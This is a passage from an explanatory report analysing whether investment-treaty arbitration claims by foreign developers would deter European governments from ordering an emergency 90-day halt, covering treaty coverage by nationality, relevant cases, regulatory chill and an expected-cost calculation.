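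An investor's nationality can decide the outcome even within a single case. Four investors from EU countries and one from Switzerland jointly brought an energy claim against Poland. According to the Swedish Supreme Court's *In a case concerning the invalidity of an arbitral award*, the award was invalid for the four EU investors but remained valid for the Swiss one.

Chinese developers may have better treaty coverage than American ones, because China has investment treaties with every EU state except Ireland. Many of the older treaties allow arbitration only about the amount of compensation for an expropriation, which would be little use after a 90-day halt. A June 2026 ruling might help investors get around such limits. According to Mondaq's *Swedish Supreme Court*, the court allowed a British-Georgian investor to use a form of arbitration that Georgia had offered in another treaty, because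 his own treaty promised him treatment as good as that of other foreign investors. The court stressed that this depends on each treaty's wording, and a developer with no treaty has no such promise to rely on.

| Developer's home country | Who orders the halt | Can it bring a treaty claim? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Poland or one of the other eight states | Yes, if it has an investment there |
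| United States | Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Sweden or the UK | Only through a suitable third country |
| France | Another EU state | No, under EU law |
| China | An EU state other than Ireland | Often, but sometimes only for expropriation |
| Any | European Commission | Probably not |

The Commission is not a party to these bilateral treaties, so the developer would have to sue the member state that enforced the order. In *Electrabel v Hungary* (2012), a tribunal held that Hungary was not liable for doing what a binding Commission decision required. A developer would have a better claim if the state had gone further than the Commission required.

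### Would the prospect of an award deter a government?

Critics of investment treaties worry about "regulatory chill", in which a government drops or delays a useful measure because it fears a claim. Rikard Allvin, a Swedish writer on trade, told the broadcaster SVT that Huawei was probably also trying to deter other countries, according to Elektroniktidningen. If so, it had little success. Estonia restricted Elisa's use of Huawei equipment later in 2022, and Romania rejected Huawei's application for authorisation in February 2024. However, there is no record of which governments, if any, considered a ban and quietly gave up.

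The clearest example of a delay comes from tobacco. In 2013 New Zealand said it would wait for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's plain packaging before introducing its own. It passed its law in 2016, after Philip Morris had lost the arbitration against Australia.

Studies disagree about whether investment treaties discourage governments from regulating. Christine Côté's 2014 doctoral thesis on health, safety and environmental rules found no clear evidence that they had. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Nadine Scott (2016) interviewed officials in Canada and found that ministries had started to check new proposals for the risk of trade and investment claims. Both findings could be right, because officials can change a proposal before it becomes public. Neither study examined a measure that a government adopted within days to prevent a possible catastrophe.

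The deterrent would probably be fairly weak. Suppose a tribunal would award the developer only its €90 million in continuing costs, and the chance of this is 25%, slightly below the share of concluded treaty cases that investors have won. The expected award is €22.5 million, and lawyers and experts add €7.5 million, for a total of €30 million. If the government fears an accident that would cost €27 billion, it should still halt the run if the accident's probability exceeds about 0.1%.

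That calculation leaves out the developer's loss, which a government might ignore if the developer is foreign. Once that loss is included, the halt is worthwhile only above 1%. The prospect of an award would make the government give some weight to the foreign company's loss, but much less than it would if it cared about everyone equally. On these figures, treaties would be more likely to permit too many halts than too few.

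The risk might matter more to a small country. The full €270 million would be more than 1% of Estonia's annual state budget, and ministers may pay more attention to the largest possible bill than to its probability. But the minister who signs the order would probably have left office before the tribunal decided. The threat of arbitration therefore seems more likely to discourage a parliament debating halt powers for months than a minister who has to decide overnight.
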